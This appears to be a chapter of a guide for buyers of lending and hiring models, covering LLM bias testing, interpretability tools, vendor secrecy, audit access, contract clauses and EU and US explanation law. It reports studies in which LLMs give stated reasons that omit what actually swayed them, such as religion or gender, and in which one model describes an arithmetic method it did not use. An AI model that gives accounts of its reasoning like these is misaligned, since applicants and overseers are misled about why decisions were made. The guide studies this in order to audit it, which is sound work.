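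These 2026 tests all used open-weight models, because outsiders can't read the raw reasoning of the newest closed ones. They also relied on planted information. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instead looked for factors that already influence models' decisions on loans, jobs and university places. In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval, and never cited religion as a factor.

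Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12% of the responses where the decision flipped. A lender might never think to test for a preference for formal writing, but two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3 to 4 points, also mostly without citing tone.

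A factor mentioned in a model's written reasoning may not have been decisive. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for raising doubts about a decision than for defending it. The buyer should investigate if the reasoning mentions an applicant's likely pregnancy, but the lack of such a mention does not rule out discrimination.

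### What research on the internals can show

Researchers who can see inside a model do not have to rely on what it writes. In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To make one, the researchers train a second network that is easier to interpret to imitate parts of the model. Many units in this network respond to recognisable concepts, and the graph traces which concepts contributed to which others, from the prompt to the answer. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

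They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. The graph showed one path estimating the total and another working out its last digit. The model gave the right answer, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the one, which did not match the calculation in the graph.

Attribution graphs are still far from useful for explaining a rejected job application. Anthropic's researchers said they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also said that a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse, and a CV has hundreds. The second network only approximates the original, so the graph may also misrepresent how the original model works.

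A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one thing from a model's internal activity, such as whether the model will use a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which Mirtaheri and Belkin applied probes before the model had written any reasoning. These probes predicted hint use as well as an LLM did after reading the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than that LLM.

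Both techniques require access to the model's internals, which the standard interfaces to closed models do not provide. A buyer with an open-weight model could hire specialists to try them. Probes are the more practical of the two and can be used to flag decisions for review, but the specialists must know in advance what to look for. Neither technique yet gives a buyer a dependable list of reasons for a single decision.

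### Using an LLM to explain another model

Suppose the lender keeps its boosted trees to make the decisions and uses an LLM only to write the letters to applicants. The LLM would not affect who gets a loan, but it could still give a false reason for the decision. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use with LendingClub loans, two credit models and three LLMs: GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

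In one experiment, each LLM received the correct ranking of features for 500 applicants and had to return it in a set format. Of 3,000 outputs, 2,999 were correct. The exception changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months", an error that could matter a great deal in a refusal letter.

In the other experiment, the LLMs were given the applicant's features, the predicted risk and whether the borrower had repaid, but not the ranking. Their task was to name the four most important of the 24 features. Four features picked at random would include, on average, 17% of the real top four.

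| Credit model | Matches without examples | Matches with two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6–20% | 18–52% |
| Boosted trees | 10–23% | 20–38% |

Without examples, the LLMs did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. Geng and colleagues suggest that the LLMs relied on general ideas about credit risk. A newer LLM might have better general ideas, but one applicant's features and score still wouldn't show how the credit model weighed those features. The LLM would have to test the credit model to find out.

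The lender should therefore calculate the reasons with a tested attribution method and use the LLM only to word them. Even this goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the LLM in the experiment was asked to produce a ranked list, not a letter. In free prose, an LLM could get the direction of an effect wrong or invent a cause. With only a few dozen possible reasons, the lender could write one approved sentence for each and skip the LLM. That may be the safest choice for a US bank, since the US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

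### An LLM that screens job applications

Suppose a company buys software in which an LLM reads each CV and returns "interview" or "reject" with a short reason. It rejects a woman for "limited leadership experience", and the company wants to know whether that was the real reason. (The test results here are invented.)

The company first runs the applicant's CV 20 times unchanged, and the software rejects her 14 times, so the original decision was partly luck. The company then adds a line saying that she led a team of six for two years, and the rejections fall to five. This suggests that leadership experience matters, which gives the stated reason some support. Finally, the company restores the original CV but gives her a man's name and pronouns, and the software rejects the application 12 times. The difference between 14 and 12 is too small to mean anything in 20 runs. A test on one CV can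 confirm that a factor with a large effect matters, but it will miss a bias of a few percentage points.

To look for a small bias, the company takes 1,000 past CVs and runs each one twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The decision is the same for 930 of them. For 50, only the woman gets an interview, and for 20, only the man does. The software therefore favours women by 3 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether such a gap could be chance. It considers only the pairs in which the decision changed:

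(50 − 20)<sup>2</sup> / (50 + 20) = 12.9

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a result of 12.9 or higher would occur less than once in a thousand times. The company should also run the unchanged CVs twice to see how often the decision flips at random. Random flips should go in both directions about equally, so they would not explain a gap of 50 to 20. But because some flips may be random, the company can't attribute any particular flip to the name.

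The company then reads the model's stated reasons for the 70 changed decisions. If only four mention gender, the company has found an influence that the model nearly always leaves out of its reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues count an influence as unstated if the model cites it in no more than 30% of such cases.

The 2,000 runs would cost only about $104 at Claude Fable 5.2's listed prices if each used 1,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, including the reasoning. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used a larger test, with 24,024 pairs of applicants for 6,006 job postings, to compare distinctively Black and white names.

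The direction of the bias can depend on what the software produces. Among the seven LLMs that Arcuschin and colleagues tested on interview decisions, five had an unstated bias towards women of about 3 to 5 percentage points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older LLMs to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. The two versions of each CV had the same work history, education and skills. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 3%. Software that recommends both interviews and pay could therefore favour women on one and men on the other.

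The company should test every output it uses, including any summary that recruiters read instead of the CV. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how an LLM's summary can present an applicant differently when only the name changes.

If the company finds a bias, telling the LLM to ignore gender may not remove it. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which such simple instructions failed once the prompts included realistic details about the job. Removing names and pronouns is a better start, but other words can bias the LLM in a similar way. In a separate test on 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues compared stereotypically male descriptions, such as "decisive", with stereotypically female ones, such as "empathetic". The male descriptions raised the salary estimate in every case, whether the name at the top was a man's or a woman's. The company would therefore have to rerun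 the test on the edited CVs and vary the descriptions as well.

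## What vendors keep secret and what buyers can obtain by contract

An LLM would be hard to understand even if its developer published everything about it. Other models are opaque mainly because the vendor won't disclose how they work. In two US cases, people evaluated with such a model went to court over it, and both times the vendor kept the model's workings secret.

### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

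COMPAS is a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using their criminal file and an interview. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the scoring method as a trade secret. The leading case on COMPAS is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's record on supervision when he ruled out probation. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

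Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS score without knowing how Northpointe weighted its factors. He also objected that COMPAS relied on group data and took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him 7–0 (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016).

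Earlier rulings had forbidden judges to rely on parts of a report that the defendant could not see. The justices distinguished those cases because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his past arrests. Loomis could correct the answers and argue that other facts proved the scores wrong. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

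The Wisconsin Supreme Court's conditions bar a judge from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. The judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the scores. Any report containing the scores must warn that the vendor has withheld the weighting and that nobody has yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

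This reasoning protects a defendant against wrong inputs but not against a bad formula. In the same way, an applicant for a loan can confirm that she missed two payments without learning whether each one cost her 15 points or 50. Secrecy even prevented the parties from agreeing on how COMPAS used sex. The state said that it compared each offender with others of the same sex, while Loomis said that it counted being male as a risk factor. The justices approved the use of sex without settling which was true. (Whether COMPAS predicts any better than a few simple rules is a separate dispute.)

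Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe, the vendor now called equivant, had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over Abrahamson's objection. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may consider the scores but may not rely on them. Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* omits that distinction from its title, which states that the court "affirms the use of COMPAS in sentencing".

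### The Houston teachers' case

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model it licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. The software divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and a teacher who scores below −2 gets the lowest of five ratings. The district made low scores a ground for not renewing teachers' contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective.

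The vendor, SAS, refused to reveal its algorithms and software to the teachers or the district. According to the 2017 ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas), the district never checked the teacher scores it received and hired nobody else to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the computer code than any teacher had. The district admitted mistakes could occur, but said correcting one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

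The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss their claim that the district had denied them procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something protected, in this case a job. He reasoned that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He followed an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the laboratory had destroyed them.

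Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. He wrote that the constitution lets governments use blunt tools even if they produce only marginal results. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas therefore never found that EVAAS was inaccurate, and it did not order SAS to disclose anything. Smith wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy while "leaving the trade secrets intact".

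The ruling allowed the claim to go to trial, but the district settled in October 2017. It agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The union's side said in an American Federation of Teachers statement that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

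The two outcomes probably differed mostly because of how much each decision relied on the score. Loomis's judge said that the scores had not affected the sentence, whereas Houston had based a dismissal policy on its teachers' scores. Loomis could also check his 21 answers, but a Houston teacher's score depended on test results from other teachers' classes, which she could not see.

Due process limits what governments do, so neither ruling gives a rejected applicant a claim against a private lender. The rulings still matter to anyone buying a model, because in each case the public body had to defend a method it could not explain, in Houston because SAS kept the method secret.

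### Why vendors keep models secret

Vendors have good reasons not to publish a model. A scoring formula that took years to develop may fit on one page, and a competitor who obtains it can use it without doing the research. The training data may contain the personal records of other lenders' customers. Applicants who know the exact rules may find ways around them. For example, if a score uses card balances on the last day of the month, someone could pay off a card on the 30th and borrow the money back on the 1st.

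Vendors' reasons for secrecy are much weaker when the request comes from a customer's validator who will keep the material confidential. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes safeguards that draw on practice in other industries. A vendor can let auditors run their analyses on its own servers through an interface that prevents them from copying the model. It can also have them work in a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Financial auditors accept confidentiality terms and rules against conflicts of interest, and the paper suggests that similar rules could make an AI auditor no more likely to leak secrets than the developer's own staff.

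Technical barriers do little to protect a very simple model, because a lender with query access can reconstruct a secret points table. The vendor's main protection is the confidentiality clause in the contract, and a vendor that already relies on one gives up little by disclosing the table to the lender.

### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues sort access to a model into levels. They call the lowest "black-box access". This section uses the clearer term "query access", since a model can be a black box for other reasons. The table applies their levels to the lender.

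| Level | What the lender receives | Checks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The output for any application it submits | Accuracy on its own past borrowers, approval rates by group, counterfactuals, LIME, Kernel SHAP |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Some of what happens between input and output, such as the leaf an applicant reaches in each tree, or an LLM's token probabilities | Which past borrowers the model groups together; how close an LLM's decision was |
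| Full model ("white-box") | Every tree or weight, with freedom to run and modify the model | Tree SHAP, a direct reading of the model's rules, probes, systematic searches for inputs that make it fail |
| Documentation and training records ("outside-the-box") | Source code, training data, design decisions, the vendor's own test results | Whether the training data resembles the lender's applicants, where a fault came from, which tests the vendor left out |

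*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which uses the same levels, notes that each of the first three includes the ones before it, while the last is separate. A lender could therefore receive all 800 trees of a model and still not know whether the vendor trained them on borrowers from a boom or a recession. It could also receive a long technical file and be unable to run the model.

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can prove that a model has a fault, but no finite number can prove that it has none. A vendor that knows the test cases can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) does not dispute that some audits need more, but argues that query access is the necessary minimum, because the outputs come from the system itself and show how it would behave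 in practice. A technical file could describe an older version or leave out a fault. For this reason, a lender that may win only one concession should probably seek query access first, and then bargain for the training records.

A contract should list the items the buyer will receive, because researchers define terms such as "grey-box access" differently. Casper and colleagues use that term to mean a limited view of the model's inner workings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a company typically holds when it runs another firm's model, with no view of the model's internals. That paper also counts training data as part of white-box access, which Casper and colleagues do not.

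Outside auditors of the most advanced AI systems can seldom do more than query them. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes deeper access as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Competition is also making companies more restrictive about their data and model designs, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), although some developers publish their models. A lender buying a scorecard from a specialist firm should have a better chance of getting access, because it is a paying customer and the firm has far less to keep secret.

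### What vendors disclose when asked

The best evidence on voluntary disclosure concerns the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI to government. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments founded in 2023 that has since grown to more than 600 public organisations. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies.

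Two researchers scored each form from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), using a published rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score and ten got the middle one. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Even the forms with the middle score rarely specified which populations the data covered.

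Twenty-one of the 39 forms gave no performance results. Eighteen of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but no number. Other vendors gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, which would have let buyers compare products. Some answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report.

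The interviews help explain these answers. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so many vendors treated theirs as an advertisement. They also feared that competitors would use public-records requests to obtain whatever they wrote. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". Others lacked the information because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about how that company had trained it. Some buyers showed little interest in the details. One official wanted to know how a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

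Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should not judge a product's quality by the form alone, but that it is useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor claims to manage bias through "a mandatory human review process," the buyer can ask what the reviewers do. One official said that a vendor answered as well as it could because it trusted her agency not to use the answers against it. The researchers recommend following up the form with independent audits, pilots or tests.

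The sample is small, and every vendor had volunteered for a scheme that promotes disclosure, so other vendors may well disclose less. The scores also depend on how the researchers matched the rubric to the form's questions. But much of the vagueness seems to arise because the form is public. A lender can ask a vendor the same 23 questions under a confidentiality agreement and should expect fuller answers, except to the questions about other companies' models.

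### What to put in the tender and the contract

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs. The procurement standard IEEE 3119-2025 (IEEE, 2025) sets out steps for defining the problem, evaluating vendors, and negotiating and monitoring the contract. IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, written when the project began, lists government bodies as the intended users, but a lender could follow the same steps.

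The most detailed public source of contract wording is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The clauses are voluntary and do not represent the Commission's official position. A lighter version covers other AI systems. The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* recommends the clauses to lawyers who draft private contracts too.

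The clauses give the buyer strong access rights. The supplier must hand over technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, main design choices and training data origins, and includes signed test reports. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may appoint an independent auditor. The supplier must make its staff available for interviews. It may charge a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit finds that it has broken its obligations.

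An optional clause obliges the supplier to give the buyer whatever the buyer needs to explain how the system produced a particular output and to let affected people verify this, including source code and data. The buyer may share this information with them as far as necessary. With that clause in its contract, the Houston school district could have given a dismissed teacher the means to check her score, though SAS might have refused to sign.

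The clauses are much weaker on explanations. They require the system to be transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but the annex for the measures to achieve this is blank, as is the required level of accuracy. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that the accompanying commentary does little to show buyers how to put the clauses into practice. A lender that copies the clauses without filling in the annexes will have strong rights to inspect a system but no standard to judge it against.

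The definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the supplier did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. Planned quarterly retraining may therefore not trigger an extra audit or new documentation, even if half of the explanations change, so the lender's right to advance notice should cover every new version.

Several other rights are easy to forget:

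- A test environment with a stated number of queries. The EU clauses oblige the supplier to run tests in the buyer's environment on request, but the lender also needs to run its own. A single ALE plot can take tens of thousands of queries, so an allowance of a few hundred would be useless.
- Permission to build a surrogate model for validation, which a standard ban on reverse engineering might otherwise rule out.
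- Help with complaints by a deadline, such as five working days, including a person who can answer questions about a single refusal.
- Records after the contract ends. The EU clauses entitle the buyer to the system's logs. The lender should also keep every score with its explanation and model version, because an applicant may complain after the vendor has gone.

### Turning "the model shall be explainable" into a clause

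A vendor could satisfy the requirement "the model shall be explainable" with a chart of the ten most important features. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, warn that a vague requirement risks leaving explanation as a "best-effort feature". They recommend that buyers specify what the vendor must explain, to whom and at what stage, and how the buyer will verify this before accepting the system. Their method turns a principle, such as transparency, into a requirement about what users must be able to see or do, and then into a contract clause. They have not yet tested the method on real purchases.

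For the lender, the principle is that a refused applicant should learn the real reasons for her refusal. The requirement is that each refusal comes with reasons that match what the model did. A clause might then read as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

1. With every score at or above the refusal limit, the vendor shall supply the four features that raised the score most, the number of percentage points each one added, and the model version. The vendor shall calculate these figures by comparison with applicants whom the lender approved in the previous twelve months.
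2. The vendor shall also supply two alternative sets of changes, using only the features listed in Schedule A, that would bring the score below the limit, or state that it found none.
3. Before accepting any version of the model, the lender shall select 300 refused applications without disclosing its selection in advance. For each, it shall find the most similar other applicant on the four named features, using the measure in Schedule B. The version fails if the model approves more than 30 of these 300 applicants.
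4. The lender shall run every set of changes supplied under paragraph 2 for these applications through the model. The version fails if any of them leaves the score at or above the limit.
5. The vendor shall give 60 days' notice of a new version, make it available for these tests, and keep the current version in service until the new one passes.
6. If a version fails, the vendor has 30 days to correct it. After that the lender may end the contract without charge and recover any fees paid in advance.

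Paragraph 3 sets the fidelity threshold, using a test adapted from the lookalike test in the FinRegLab study. The limit is 30 approvals in 300, or 10%. A tool with a true rate of 4%, like the better ones in that study, would average 12 approvals and almost never exceed 30. A mediocre tool with a true rate of 15% would average 45 and have only about a 1% chance of passing.

Sample size matters as much as the percentage. If the lender tested only 50 refusals and allowed five approvals, the limit would still be 10%, but the mediocre tool would pass about 22% of the time. A contractual requirement of "90% fidelity" is barely more enforceable than a requirement of explainability unless the contract also specifies the test, the sample size and who is in the sample.

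Paragraph 4 can demand perfection because the vendor can check each altered file by running it through its own model before sending it. Some vendors will probably reply that they found no changes for a large share of applicants, particularly if the model has hundreds of features. The lender could also cap that share, or at least ask bidders to report it and give credit for a low figure. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish such minimum requirements from criteria for ranking the bids that meet them.

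The clause tests the explanations but not the people who use them. Abbasi and colleagues recommend acceptance tests in which representative users work through realistic scenarios. The lender could give loan officers 20 explained refusals, some with a deliberate error in the file, and require that they find most of the errors. The features in Schedule A and the wording sent to applicants must also meet any legal duties the lender has to them.

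A large vendor may refuse to negotiate with a small lender. The lender can still publish the clause in its tender and see which vendors accept it. If a vendor refuses to allow even the test in paragraph 3, the lender has a good reason to look elsewhere. A vendor whose product runs on another company's LLM cannot honestly accept the whole clause, because it does not control the model or know when the developer will retire it. It can offer at most a dated snapshot of the model, prompt notice of the snapshot's retirement, and enough queries to test the replacement.

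## What buyers must explain to the people affected

A lender can negotiate good access to a model and test it thoroughly, but still be unable to use it lawfully because the lender cannot tell applicants why they were refused. The European Union (EU) and the United States both entitle loan applicants to an explanation but differ on what it must contain, so a purchased model may meet only one of the two standards.

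### The €10 phone contract

The leading EU ruling on what people affected by automated decisions must be told is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells such assessments. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how D&B had reached its result.

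The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment to CK. D&B had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had counted equally towards it. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to tell her nothing more. In 2019 a federal court ruled that what D&B had told her was not enough for her to understand the score. D&B supplied nothing more, but the City Council of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK then went to an administrative court in Vienna.

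The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's information was also wrong. The score CK received indicated very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert said D&B should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

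The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that much. The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In most such cases, they can also give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

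On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data D&B used. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also be able to understand how D&B used them. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse D&B from giving this explanation.

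The Court of Justice reasoned that people need the explanation to contest the decision, so it has to be concise and easy to understand. Handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step does not meet this duty, so the formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. It left that for the Vienna court to decide.

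The word "actually" matters to any lender that relies on post-hoc explanations. The Court held that if the score D&B gave CK differed from the score behind the refusal, D&B had to explain the difference. By the same reasoning, if a surrogate tree would have approved an applicant whom the lender refused, the tree does not describe the procedure the lender applied to her. But the Court did not consider explanation software, so it is still unclear how much approximation judges would accept.

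Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The person may receive only part of the information, but should not be refused all of it. Eric Loomis had no such protection in Wisconsin, where even the justices never learned how COMPAS weighted its factors.

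Less than two weeks after the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about what the ruling meant for credit scoring.

A lender cannot easily avoid the GDPR by having a loan officer sign each refusal. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. If the officer truly weighs the score against other evidence, the GDPR right may not apply, but other EU laws now cover many of those cases.

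### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, including credit assessment and recruitment. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". In the running example, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

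According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, the vendor must give the lender instructions for use and make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it appropriately. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, recommends explanation methods as a way to comply with several parts of the article. But Article 13 does not name a method or specify how accurately an explanation must reflect the model, so a vendor could use a fairly poor tool and still claim to comply.

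Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the applicant can demand that the lender give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main points of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output.

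The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86, as worded, may require less. A lender could tell a rejected applicant that a model estimated her risk, an officer reviewed the estimate, and missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. It is unclear whether the lender would also have to explain how the model arrived at the estimate.

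The EU changed the timetable in July 2026, days before most of the Act was due to apply. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), except those for the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

| Right or duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation of automated decisions | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, on the face of the text |
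| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13, for credit assessment and other Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This delays Article 13, which is in Section 2 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 13*). Article 86 is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so it keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, had already given that date.

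Even so, Article 86 may do little for applicants before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. Article 111(2) also exempts systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers the lender as well as the vendor, and Article 86 as well as Article 13. The amending regulation does not specify how these provisions interact.

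The exemption for older systems also covers every identical copy sold after the deadline, if the vendor sold the first one before it. A lender that signs a contract in 2028 could therefore receive a model that Article 13 doesn't cover, so it should write that article's duties into the contract. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

For an ordinary consumer loan, the uncertainty over Article 86 matters less, because the revised Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants a similar right. SmarterArticles reports that consumers can request a clear explanation of a credit assessment, including its logic and risks, whenever the assessment involves any automated processing of personal data. They can also ask for human intervention and a review of the decision. Directives take effect through national laws, so the lender has to check the rules in each country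 where it operates.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 may matter most to people such as job applicants, if a recruiter uses a system's recommendation but makes the final decision.

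### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons. According to Cooley's *CFPB warns complex consumer credit decision models may violate ECOA* (2022), it is not enough to cite the lender's internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually choose up to four reasons from a standard list, which includes balances that are too high compared with credit limits. In the FinRegLab study, the explanation tools also had to identify four features.

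This duty is narrower than the EU's because it covers only credit, but it applies regardless of how much of the decision is automated. It also requires less explanation, since the lender must state the main reasons for the refusal but does not have to describe the model's procedure or every item of data it used.

Federal guidance once addressed lenders whose complex algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying the reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that these lenders must still give specific reasons. According to Cooley, a lender that cannot do so breaks the law, however complex its technology. The circular did not tell lenders how to comply.

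The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, so a lender should not cite it as current guidance in December 2026. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. The circular had only made explicit that the duty has no exception for models too complex to explain.

### One refusal under both sets of rules

The three-feature scorecard gave the applicant in the earlier example a 40% risk of default, which is above the lender's limit. The table shows how the lender might word the refusal in each jurisdiction.

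| | Should satisfy the rule | Would not satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Regulation B) | "Your balances are too high compared with your credit limits, and you have missed two payments." | "You did not reach the qualifying score on our credit scoring system." |
| EU (GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22) | "Our model estimated a 40% risk that you would not repay, and we refuse applications at 30% or above. It used three facts about you. Using 90% of your available credit and missing two payments raised the estimate, and five years in your job lowered it. If you had been using 67% of your credit or less, we would have approved the loan. You can ask a member of staff to review this decision." | "log-odds of default = −3.0 + 2.0 × share of credit used + 0.5 × missed payments − 0.04 × years in job" |

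The formula describes the model exactly and would be very useful to the lender's validator. It is not an adequate explanation for applicants, because most of them could not use it to understand or contest a refusal. The lender must therefore still write a proper explanation even when the model has a high grade for interpretability, though a high grade makes this much easier.

The short American notice would probably not be enough in the EU, because it does not mention her time in the job or say how the model used her data. A counterfactual alone might not be enough either. If the lender told her only that she needed to use less credit, she would not learn that her missed payments had counted, and could not point out that one was a bank error. The longer letter combines both kinds of information and names the principal reasons, so it should be enough in the United States too.

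Now suppose the lender uses the model with 800 boosted trees and 60 features. The lender can no longer work out the reasons by hand, so it depends on an explanation tool. If the tool performs no better than LIME did on complex models in the FinRegLab study, the American notice will give specific reasons that are often false, and a notice that names a minor factor does not meet the duty to give the principal reasons.

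A good SHAP tool would probably be enough for the American notice. The EU letter is harder to write, because a list of 60 features is not concise and there may be no realistic change that would have led to approval. The lender could group related features, describe the most influential groups, and make the full list available separately. No court in the rulings described here has approved that solution, so the lender would take some legal risk.

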